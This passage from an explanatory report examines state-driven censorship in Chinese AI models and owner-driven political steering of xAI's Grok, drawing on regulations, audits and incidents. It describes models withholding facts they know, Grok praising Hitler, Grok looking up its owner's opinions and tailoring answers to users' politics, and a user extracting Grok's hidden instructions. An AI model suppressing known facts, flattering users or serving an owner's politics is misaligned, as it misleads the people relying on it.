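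The pace of approvals rose during 2026. In January and February, 48 services completed the process, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and 133 completed it in September and October. The official totals count only successful filings, so they don't show how many applications failed or what companies had to change.

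Another 955 apps and features went through a simpler registration with a local office. They use models that have already completed the national filing, so a model's political limits carry over to every app built on it. Each app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. Users can therefore find out which approved model an app uses, but not which words or questions the model's developer put on the lists.

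Foreign companies can also file their AI services in China. Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) links to a report that the Chinese filing for Apple's AI service, Apple Intelligence, had been extended to tablets and laptops.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, China's legislature added provisions on the safety and development of AI to the Cybersecurity Law, which ranks above the ministries' own rules. The provisions took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree (2025). The Interim Measures rely on this law for many of their penalties.

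Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 require companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's hidden data. The labels should make it easier to trace a text to the service that generated it, but they don't change what a chatbot answers. By February 2026 the authorities were cracking down on false information that people had spread without an AI label, according to a later newsletter from Merits & Tree.

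The largest change concerns AI companions. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes measures that took effect on July 15, 2026, and cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional contact. The measures exempt customer service, work and study assistants. Much of the text deals with addiction, suicide and the protection of children, who may not have virtual partners or family members.

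The rules also set political limits, some of which go further than before. Companions may not promote "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own. Training data must conform to socialist core values. A company must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, and app stores must check that it has done so.

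The measures also restore fines similar in size to those in the abandoned 2023 draft. A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The maximum doubles if the violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm.

### The government's reasons and its critics

The stated aims of the Interim Measures are the healthy development of AI, national security and the public interest, and the rights of citizens and organizations. A CAC official gave the same aims for the companion rules, according to Fudan University (2026). Chen Liang, the dean of an AI law school in Chongqing, told the state-run Economic Information Daily (2026) that the companion rules will lead companies to make healthier products instead of maximizing immersion and user loyalty.

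Much of this is reasonable. Governments elsewhere also worry about discrimination, privacy, fraud and chatbots that encourage suicide. The 2024 document even tells companies to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself or help make biological weapons.

Critics reply that "safety" covers two very different things, one of which is political censorship. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published an English version of a draft companion standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*. Its translators note that "safety" includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering material about China. Zou and Zhang, who study the Interim Measures, likewise describe the safety of information content as a particular concern of the regulation.

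The critics are right about this. A ban on harming the national image protects the government's reputation, but it does not seem to protect users from any danger. The government could drop the three political risks and keep the other 28. Because all 31 are in one list, with one pass rate and one filing, a company that accepts the protections for users must also accept those for the Party.

It's less certain how strictly the authorities apply these rules. CSET's translators doubt that the more demanding parts of the 2025 standard can be enforced, because Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly. Officials may care much more about a chatbot's answers on Xi Jinping than about its records of consent for personal data.

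### Why a limit on refusals favours soft censorship

An ordinary refusal contains none of the political risks on the list, so if the content test were the only one, the safest way to pass would be to refuse every question about China. The 5 percent limit on unnecessary refusals prevents this.

The company must include questions about China's political system among those the model should not refuse. If the model refuses a question about the strengths and weaknesses of one-party rule, for example, it uses up one of its 15 permitted refusals. If it describes the weaknesses frankly, a checker may decide that the answer harms the national image. An answer that praises the system's stability and mentions some remaining challenges passes both tests. Training the model until it passes is therefore enough to produce propaganda, without anyone ordering the company to write it.

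Companies must also make answers agree better with "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Because China censors its press, the mainstream view of a political question is likely to be close to the official one. The 2024 document also required companies to check users' messages in every conversation to guide the model towards "positive" content. The 2025 standard omits that clause, although the Interim Measures still encourage content that is "positive, healthy, and uplifting".

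The limit on refusals might prevent cautious companies from blocking every question that mentions China, including harmless ones about geography or festivals. A partial answer can also contain more information than an error message, although its omissions are harder to notice.

This account of the incentive is an inference from the rules, which still allow plenty of hard censorship. The company writes both refusal banks itself, so it can put a question about Tiananmen among those the model must refuse. It can also add an output filter after the model has passed. TC260-003 already had the 5 percent limit in February 2024, and DeepSeek's chatbot was still refusing to discuss Tiananmen a year later.

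Companies also have a commercial reason to reduce refusals, because users dislike them. This could explain part of the shift away from refusals that Ozerov found in recent Chinese models, but not why the new answers follow the official line. The content rules would produce such answers, but so could training text already full of state media.

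## What tests of Chinese models show

The approval rules give companies reasons to censor, but only tests of the models can show what the companies did. In the most cited test, Pan and Xu, political scientists at Stanford and Princeton, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They published the results in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026.

### The questions and the models

Pan and Xu took their topics from events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and blocked Wikipedia pages. The government had blocked these pages individually before it banned all of Chinese-language Wikipedia in 2015. Each question is "Please tell me about" followed by a person, event, law or organization. The full list includes world-famous topics, such as the man who faced the tanks near Tiananmen Square, and local ones, such as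 protests over lead poisoning in a single county.

Thirty of the questions cover less sensitive subjects, including Xi Jinping, China's charity law and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The government allows public discussion of these subjects or promotes its own account of them, and the researchers confirmed that the Chinese search engine Baidu returned information on each.

The Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, all from 2023, and a DeepSeek model from 2025. The other five were American: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Meta's Llama 2, and a version of Llama 2 without its usual restrictions. The researchers ran the full list through most models 100 times, in a new random order each time.

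### Refusals, short answers and errors

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 3 percent. Some summaries, including CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, give the Chinese range as 30 to 60 percent, which leaves out ChatGLM. The questions were mostly about subjects the Chinese government censors, so these rates don't show how often the models refuse in everyday use.

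BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues such as the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans, and then protests. It seldom refused questions about Chinese leaders and policies. The order was similar for the other Chinese models.

The Chinese models also gave shorter answers. BaiChuan's averaged 172 characters, the fewest of any model. Part of the gap arises because refusals are short. With refusals removed, most of the remaining gap comes from GPT-4o, which wrote nearly 1,000 characters per answer. DeepSeek wrote about as much as GPT-4.

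Comparing each model's own answers across the two sets of questions is more informative. Excluding refusals, DeepSeek's answers averaged about 590 characters on the less sensitive questions and about 405 on the full list, a drop of nearly a third. GPT-4o's answers were only 12 percent shorter on the full list.

DeepSeek also had the highest rate of completely inaccurate answers, about 22 percent. Ernie Bot also did clearly worse than GPT-3.5, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at a little over 8 percent, were within the range of the American models. Some inaccurate answers disputed the question. When the researchers asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one, and that everyone should obey the law.

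### Training text or later control?

The Chinese models refused the less sensitive questions far less often than the others. Their developers might have had less money and computing power, or customers who wanted something different, but those differences should have led the models to refuse both kinds of question about equally often.

Gaps that censorship has left in Chinese training text are harder to rule out as a cause of the refusals. Pan and Xu therefore asked the same questions in English, where these events are well covered. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This suggests that the training text can't fully explain why the Chinese models refuse more.

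This test doesn't separate the two causes cleanly. Waight and colleagues found that Chinese state text could also shift a small model's answers in other languages. Pan and Xu counted phrases such as "I don't know" as refusals, although a model may use them when it lacks the information.

Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the censorship. The ChatGLM version they tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused much less than the later Chinese models. This fits the view that regulation matters, but ChatGLM also had academic origins, which may explain why it refused less.

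There is more direct evidence that officials make companies change their products. Pan and Xu quote the Chinese regulator's own account of a 2025 campaign in which the company behind BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and two other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. We can't tell from this account how much of any measured refusal rate came from such orders.

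Newer versions have replaced all nine models, so the exact percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The study also didn't count some forms of censorship, such as when Ernie Bot responded to certain questions by closing the conversation and erasing it from the user's history. Ordinary users can run into censorship by accident. For example, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

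### The same request about Beijing and Washington

A comparison between companies always leaves room for other differences between them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, got around this by giving the same model the same request and changing only the place. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organizing a petition. A third were set in Chinese cities, a third in another country and a third in invented towns. The Chinese models were DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Doubao. The models refused the following shares of the English requests:

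| Models | China | Another country | Invented town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organizing a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and pointed the user to official channels. General caution can't explain this difference, because a cautious model would refuse both. The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, but the pattern is far stronger in the Chinese companies' models.

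The Chinese models also refused requests that involved organizing more often than requests that only involved criticism. They refused 54 percent of requests to mobilize people in support of the government, and 42 percent of requests to express opposition without organizing anyone. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors also care most about content that could bring people together, but they left much of the criticism online, while the models refused a good deal of it. When the researchers asked the models to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them, three of the four correctly classified 95 percent of the critical ones as involving no organizing. The models could therefore distinguish criticism from organizing, but their training or filters didn't use that distinction.

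When the team repeated the test in Chinese, the gap between China and other places shrank from 62 to about 20 percentage points. But 23 percent of the Chinese answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2 percent of the English ones, so the smaller gap may not reflect greater openness. An audit that counts only refusals would miss these evasive answers.

### DeepSeek's app and its downloaded model

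Neither study shows where in the system the censorship happens. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by the companies' own content filters as refusals, and Pan and Xu sent their questions through programming interfaces, which can also have filters. Researchers can test open-weights models without these filters. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), both post-training and the official app's filters limit the answers of DeepSeek's R1.

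In *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues studied those limits. They gathered questions on subjects that censors had removed from the Chinese web, drawing on Reddit, Twitter and a language model. They discarded any question that at least one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept about 10,000 that R1 censored. They needed this filter because many questions in an older collection asked for something harmful, and an OpenAI model had also refused about 83 percent of that collection.

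R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in the censored answers it skipped this step and gave a stock reply. In 97 percent of these cases, the reply was a positive statement about China, such as a claim that Taiwan has always belonged to it. The other 3 percent were open refusals. The app's well-known refusals therefore probably come largely from its filters, while the downloaded model mostly repeats the official position.

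The missing reasoning is much more likely to come from examples DeepSeek used in post-training than from web pages. A model could learn an official phrase about Taiwan from web pages, but they wouldn't teach it to skip its reasoning whenever Taiwan comes up.

To measure how often R1 censors, the researchers wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. The 10,000 questions can't show this, because the researchers chose them for having been censored by R1. On 66 of the subjects, R1 censored its answers to all 30 new questions. It censored least on the Great Leap Forward, where it censored two-thirds of its answers.

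DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13 percent of the 10,000 questions. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because almost any other model would do better on questions chosen because R1 failed them. Still, the gap is so large that much of R1's censorship probably came from its own later training.

### Facts that a model knows but withholds

Removing a model's restrictions won't help it describe an event it never learned about. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests whether censored Chinese models hold information that they deny or leave out. The researchers prepared 90 questions with known answers and tried several methods of getting truthful replies from two Qwen models. Some methods worked well, and the best also worked on DeepSeek R1 and on larger, newer models from Alibaba and MiniMax. Where the methods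 worked, the facts must already have been in the models' weights.

This is good evidence that the models were suppressing information, at least on these subjects. But the researchers chose well-known ones, which foreign sources cover extensively, so the result may not hold for obscure events, such as a small-town riot that only Chinese sites reported.

Other groups have changed the models themselves. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes work that found the parts of R1 most closely associated with censorship and removed them. The altered model answered political questions and did nearly as well as before on standard tests. The search company Perplexity instead retrained R1 on many answers about censored subjects, and Naseh and colleagues found none of the original stock replies or refusals in its version. Answers without official phrases can still be factually wrong.

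Outsiders have also altered a more recent model, Qwen3.8-27B. In October 2026, the company Interpretic AI measured censorship in the model and released a version that it says is uncensored, according to *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026). By November 1, no one else appeared to have replicated the measurements.

### The US government's evaluations

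The US government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards agency. In September 2025, CAISI reported that three DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as four American models did. The rates themselves are less dramatic than that ratio suggests. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that one of the three, V3.1, agreed with such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones.

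In December 2025, CAISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points, roughly the same as an updated version of R1, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. It agreed with only 7 percent in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. These figures can't be compared with those for V3.1 because CAISI used a different, larger set of questions.

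An English-language test would have missed most of Kimi's slant. A score for agreement with talking points doesn't show whether the slant comes from deliberate steering or inherited bias. The refusals Pan and Xu recorded are better evidence of a company's decision.

CAISI also works for a government that wants American companies to win. In its September announcement, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the evaluation shows why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Its results are therefore worth checking against those of other researchers, who have found a similar gap between languages.

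CAISI's evaluations of newer models don't show whether the censorship has changed. Its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covers only ability and cost, and its July report on Kimi K3, produced with Britain's AI Security Institute, covers only hacking skills (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

### What the newer models do

Private companies have tested more recent models. Ozerov's October 2026 tests included DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K3, of which only the DeepSeek model refused often. In September, the German AI company Aleph Alpha tested models from the same three developers on 967 sensitive topics. According to a Czech summary, Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), only 17 to 41 percent of the answers were balanced. The others repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused.

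Ozerov's results seem to contradict the high refusal rates that Liu and colleagues found. Both tests included Qwen3.8 Max, so different models can't be the whole explanation. A more likely reason is that Ozerov mainly asked questions about China, whereas Liu and colleagues asked for help with political activity there. A model may discuss human rights in China but refuse to help someone in Shanghai organize a petition.

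Small changes in a test can also affect the results, so no single percentage can describe how censored a model is. When Ozerov required yes-or-no answers, the scores changed, sometimes a lot, and the models more often showed signs of recognizing that they were being tested. When he ran Chinese models inside software for coding agents, which carry out tasks instead of just chatting, they usually refused less and endorsed fewer official positions.

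Ozerov found that some models added official terms implying that Taiwan is part of China when doing routine tasks. One was an image model from OpenAI, so the problem isn't limited to Chinese products. Someone who had asked only for help with a document might not notice the terms.

### Products built on Chinese models

These models are now part of many foreign products. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that Airbnb and Uber use Qwen, which researchers say doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. CBS says people have downloaded the model more than 3 billion times, a figure that TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* attributes to Alibaba. Hugging Face counted about 2 billion downloads in 2026, along with 151,448 models derived from Qwen.

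Whether a Chinese model's political limits carry over into another company's product depends on how that company uses the model. If it sends its users' questions to the Chinese developer's servers, the developer can still filter the answers. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a possible example. An AI agent was explaining research on DeepSeek's censorship when its text broke off mid-sentence and a line in Chinese appeared, suggesting another question. An "unknown error" followed. This abrupt switch looks more like filtering than a refusal by the model.

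A company that runs the downloaded weights itself is subject only to the censorship built into the model, which it can try to weaken by retraining. Many companies instead use *distillation*, in which they train a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Distillation seems to pass on much less of the censorship. DeepSeek released six small models distilled from R1, and Naseh and colleagues found that each censored at most 0.3 percent of the questions that R1 censored.

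A test of a newer model had a similar result. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the American company CTGT distilled a model from DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the distilled model answered that evidence shows the Chinese state held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of questions, each pairing a question about China with a similar one that didn't mention it, and found that the censorship hadn't carried over. However, CTGT tested only one pair of models, and it sells distilled models, though it says its products don't use Chinese models.

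Distillation doesn't always remove censorship. When Naseh and colleagues mixed a few dozen of R1's censored answers about Taiwan into about 1,000 other training examples, a small Qwen model trained on the mixture censored 95.5 percent of new questions about Taiwan. It also censored more questions on other Chinese political subjects, while its mathematics and science scores barely fell. The most important factor is probably whether the training examples include political answers. CTGT designed its model for financial work, so its training examples may have included few of them. A company that distills a general-purpose assistant would have more reason to check for censorship.

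## Grok and its owner

Outsiders mostly have to use rules and test results to infer how Chinese companies shape their models. They have been able to read some of the instructions given to Grok, the assistant of the American company xAI, which publishes many of Grok's system prompts. Elon Musk owns both xAI and the social network X, where Grok answers users in public and where Musk has several times promised to change an answer he disliked. This public evidence makes Grok the best documented case of a chatbot whose answers moved towards its owner's politics, although the record has important gaps.

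### Two changes that xAI blamed on employees

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, someone asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and to show the instructions it was following. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported that one of them was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Excluding sources in this way is harder to notice in a finished answer than dictating what Grok should say.

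It only partly worked. In an archived conversation that Euronews (2025) describes, Grok said it lacked the data to name anyone definitively, but still called Musk "a notable contender". After xAI removed the line, Euronews repeated the question and Grok named Musk outright.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that the instruction was real. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had added it without asking anyone, and that Musk was not involved. xAI withdrew the line once users pointed it out, and Babuschkin thought this showed that the system was working. Nothing in the public record contradicts him. But if he is right, one employee could, without approval, change what Grok told every user about the company's owner and the US president.

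It happened again three months later, in the early hours of May 14, when Grok started telling users of X about "white genocide" in South Africa after they had asked about other things, such as baseball. The South African government says there is no evidence that white people are being persecuted (Kachwala, 2025, *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*). Musk, who was born there, is among those who have called the country's land policy racist against white people. The match between the topic and his views is suggestive, but it doesn't show who made the change.

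xAI's statement, reproduced by IT-Online, blamed an unauthorized modification that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company promised to monitor Grok around the clock, to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, and to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out.

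xAI never released the altered prompt, so its promise to publish every change did not cover the one that had led to the promise. Grok told users that it had been instructed to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to work this into unrelated answers. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that Grok is not a reliable source. Grok had reported its instructions correctly in February, but in that case a company founder confirmed them. Kröger and Barkett (2025) wanted to use the May prompt in their research for *Don't Change My View* but couldn't because it was not public.

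In May, anyone reading X could see that something was wrong, because Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations. The February instruction was harder to notice because it affected only a narrow set of questions, and it might have lasted much longer if nobody had asked to see the prompt.

### The prompts of July 2025

xAI itself made the next changes, and Musk had announced them. In June, a user on X complained that Grok was too progressive because it had said that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. On July 4 he announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly".

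Over that holiday weekend, PolitiFact recounts, xAI updated the published prompt to tell Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as it could substantiate them. A version from two months earlier had only warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's abilities and dangers to the public, called the new text more aggressive than the old one. The article also describes an early effect of the update. When asked about electing more Democrats, Grok answered that it "would be detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

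Within days Grok was praising Adolf Hitler as an effective leader, making antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and temporarily withdrew the prompt.

Grok called itself "MechaHitler" again after xAI had removed the prompt that led to the name. Musk unveiled a new model, Grok 4, on July 9. According to an xAI statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes at length, when users asked the model for its surname, it searched the web, found a viral meme about "MechaHitler" and took the name from there. A chatbot that searches the web can evidently repeat its own worst answers even after its operator has removed their original cause. xAI then told Grok not to trust outside sources on its own identity.

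Many people blamed the antisemitic posts on the published line about political incorrectness. xAI's own account quoted a different text, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison didn't find this sentence in the history of the published prompts. So less than two months after promising to publish every change, xAI had been running at least one unpublished instruction. Willison attributes this to a manual process and suggests that xAI publish new prompts automatically, which would be easy to do.

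On July 15, xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers. The company therefore probably did not believe that this permission alone had caused Grok to praise Hitler.

### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Grok 4 shows users the steps it takes to answer a question. Soon after its release, users saw that these steps sometimes included looking up the views of its owner, Elon Musk. When Willison asked which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer, Grok searched X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)". A question about immigration led to the note "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration". AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed the behavior with a question about colonizing Mars. But Grok did not look up Musk's views when asked about the best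 type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

The published prompt contained no instruction to do this. For contentious topics, it called for sources "representing all parties and stakeholders". Willison guessed that Grok took Musk's views as a guide to its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. When users asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom "you" support, Grok consulted a range of sources and set out arguments for both sides.

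xAI's explanation was almost the same as Willison's. Asked what it thought, the company said, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and went looking for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". A comment that xAI added to the prompt said this was not the policy it wanted for a truth-seeking AI, and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". Meanwhile a new instruction told Grok that its responses must come from "independent analysis, not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

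This case is neither clearly inherited bias nor clearly deliberate steering. The slant didn't come from a mass of web pages, and as far as anyone knows, nobody chose it. Yet it had the usual effect of steering, because one man's posts replaced many people's views on the very subjects where that matters. Something in post-training may have encouraged the habit. Outsiders couldn't check, because at that time xAI didn't publish technical reports like those in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe how they train and test their models.

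### The New York Times test

These incidents are single answers, and people share the most shocking ones. The New York Times tried to measure the general effect of the prompts. Its reporters used Grok's programming interface to ask it 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago. They added the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates to recreate older versions of the assistant.

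By July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions (at least 21), especially those about the government or the economy. Answers to about a third (about 14) had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the Times passage that FlowingData quotes. Later changes brought Grok back closer to neutral, Digital Watch reports in *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*.

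Grok's answers to some questions changed completely. The May 16 version declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, because it had no "neutral statistics". With the July 6 prompt, Grok answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". On July 8 it said the number of genders was "potentially infinite". Three days later it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

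The clearest example of Musk's influence is Grok's answer to a user who asked it to name the greatest threat to Western civilization. Grok first answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's long-standing worries, according to WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

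The reporters also put the questions to a version of Grok sold to businesses, which ran without the public prompt. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Together with the results from the recreated versions, this is strong evidence that the prompts changed the answers. Retraining or a shift in the news could explain why Grok changed on X between May and July, but neither can explain different answers from versions that differ only in their prompts.

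The reporters could recreate only the prompts they had, and xAI had run at least one instruction that it didn't publish. Users on X may therefore have seen more extreme answers than those in the test. Counting how many answers moved right or left also doesn't show how far they moved, and a few of the 41 would probably have shifted by chance.

### What a system prompt can and can't do

A few lines of text shifted a majority of Grok's political answers within days, and xAI could undo the change just as fast.

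A third of the answers moved left, which shows how imprecise steering by prompt is. The July instructions contained no position on abortion or discrimination. They told Grok to distrust the media and draw its own conclusions, which it still had to base on what it learned in training. If that training leaned left on social questions, an instruction to think independently could easily make those answers more left-wing. This is an inference, but it fits the Times results better than the idea that a prompt moves every answer the same way.

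An operator could be more specific and tell the assistant exactly what to say about abortion, but the May incident suggests this is risky. If Grok's own account is roughly right, the May instruction specified both the topic and the desired view. Grok then raised the topic so often that users noticed within hours. Vague instructions attract less attention, but nobody can fully predict their effects, and they may have contributed to a public disaster in July.

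Other tests from 2025 suggest that Musk had less control than he wanted. Researchers from Stanford and Dartmouth had more than 10,000 Americans rate chatbots' political answers, and xAI's models were rated second furthest left among those of eight companies, according to The New Republic. *AI's Political Architecture*, from Free Systems, describes Grok as the model judged most left-wing. But Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* found Grok 4 to the right of most competitors, although still left of center. It also found Grok harsher on Musk's companies than any other model tested.

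These rankings conflict, perhaps partly because the tests used different versions of Grok and different measures. Whether a test includes the public prompt may matter even more, since a researcher who uses the API may be testing something quite different from the Grok that answers people on X.

### Grokipedia

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia of about 885,000 articles written by its model, Grok. xAI presents it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. By March 2026, AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times, according to *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026). Any slant in Grokipedia can therefore reach people who use other companies' assistants and have never used Grok.

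Koch and Posztos compared Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians. They used a classifier, a program that sorts text, to estimate how likely the author of each sentence was to support conservatives or liberals. For example, Wikipedia reports neutrally that the governor of Ohio, Mike DeWine, signed a law restricting abortion. Grokipedia begins the same sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier's estimated probability that the author supported conservatives was close to zero for Wikipedia's version and close to 100 percent for Grokipedia's.

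About nine in ten Republicans had a biography that read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. The same was true of only about half of Democrats, whose biographies had nearly the same average tone on both sites. The researchers also compared the tone with the congressional voting records of 1,022 of the politicians. Those with more conservative voting records had more conservative biographies on both sites, but the tone changed about twice as much with voting record on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia.

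The researchers conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum and doesn't favour a party. That is slightly generous, because their figures also show a general shift to the right, which applies even to a politician in the exact middle of the voting scale. The stretching and the shift cancel out only at about −0.3, on the liberal side. The average Democrat in the study must be roughly there, since Democratic biographies didn't move as a group. Grokipedia was therefore friendlier to the typical Republican but not to the typical Democrat.

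The researchers found no sign that Grokipedia helps the candidates Musk funds. Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172 on the classifier's scale, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similar races without its money. The two groups had only 27 and 31 politicians, so the researchers could have missed a small advantage for the funded candidates, but not a large one.

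*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) audited articles about members of governments, using four language models, including Grok, as judges. It found that Grokipedia is biased in favour of most politicians, particularly those on the economic right, and less so for those with socially liberal views. The Times had found a different pattern in Grok, which moved right on economics and left on social issues.

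Neither study shows that anyone at xAI ordered this. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, and they can't say whether another company's model would do the same. They also note that their classifier can't fully distinguish taking a side from describing one. Whatever the cause, Grokipedia replaces Wikipedia's many editors, who correct each other, with a single model. Users can suggest edits to Grokipedia, but xAI has not reviewed any since around April 2026.

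### How Grok answers in 2026

On election day in November 2025, conservatives on X complained that Grok was telling people to vote for Democrats. PJ Media's *Grok recommends voting Democrat when given sample ballots* (2025) describes screenshots in which Grok recommended every Democrat on a Virginia ballot. PJ Media is a partisan outlet and screenshots are weak evidence, but several users reported the same result.

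Less than a year later, a systematic test found the opposite. On October 21, 2026, the research group Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American elections. It asked about each election three times, with web search switched on, and told the models to name one candidate and not evade the question. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives the counts from Convovo's published data, from which the following table is calculated:

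| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Refusal | 375 | 313 |
| Other | 24 | 13 |

When Grok chose between the two main parties, it picked the Republican 92 percent of the time. Its preference was unusual in direction but not in strength, since GPT picked the Democrat 97 percent of the time. The models also differed sharply in how they searched and which sources they used, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026).

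Search may be an important part of the explanation. When Convovo switched search off and listed the candidates' names and parties in the question, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 elections, while GPT did so in 43. The test changed two things at once, so it can't show which one made Grok refuse.

These figures apply to the models as software companies use them. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, and OpenAI told reporters that the test doesn't reflect what ChatGPT users experience. A company that builds a voting guide on either model could still get such answers.

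Convovo also found that each request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens (the word fragments that models read) that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't see or remove. That is enough for several hundred words of instructions, though they may be harmless directions for using the search tool. Testers can no longer assume, as the Times could in 2025, that they are getting Grok without a prompt.

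Grok's political answers also vary with the user's politics. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six assistants. Scripted users revealed their politics in small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, Grok agreed with conservative users and gave liberal ones a centrist answer, while GPT agreed with both. Grok also accommodated users on gun control, though they had said nothing about it, and conceded the most to people who doubted climate change.

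Timoneda compared Grok 4.3 with the older Grok 3, which had accommodated liberals on abortion as well. An audit that asked each question only once, as an anonymous user, would have missed this change. The experiment shows that the assistant now treats liberals and conservatives differently, but not whether xAI made the change on purpose or at which stage.

### xAI's defense

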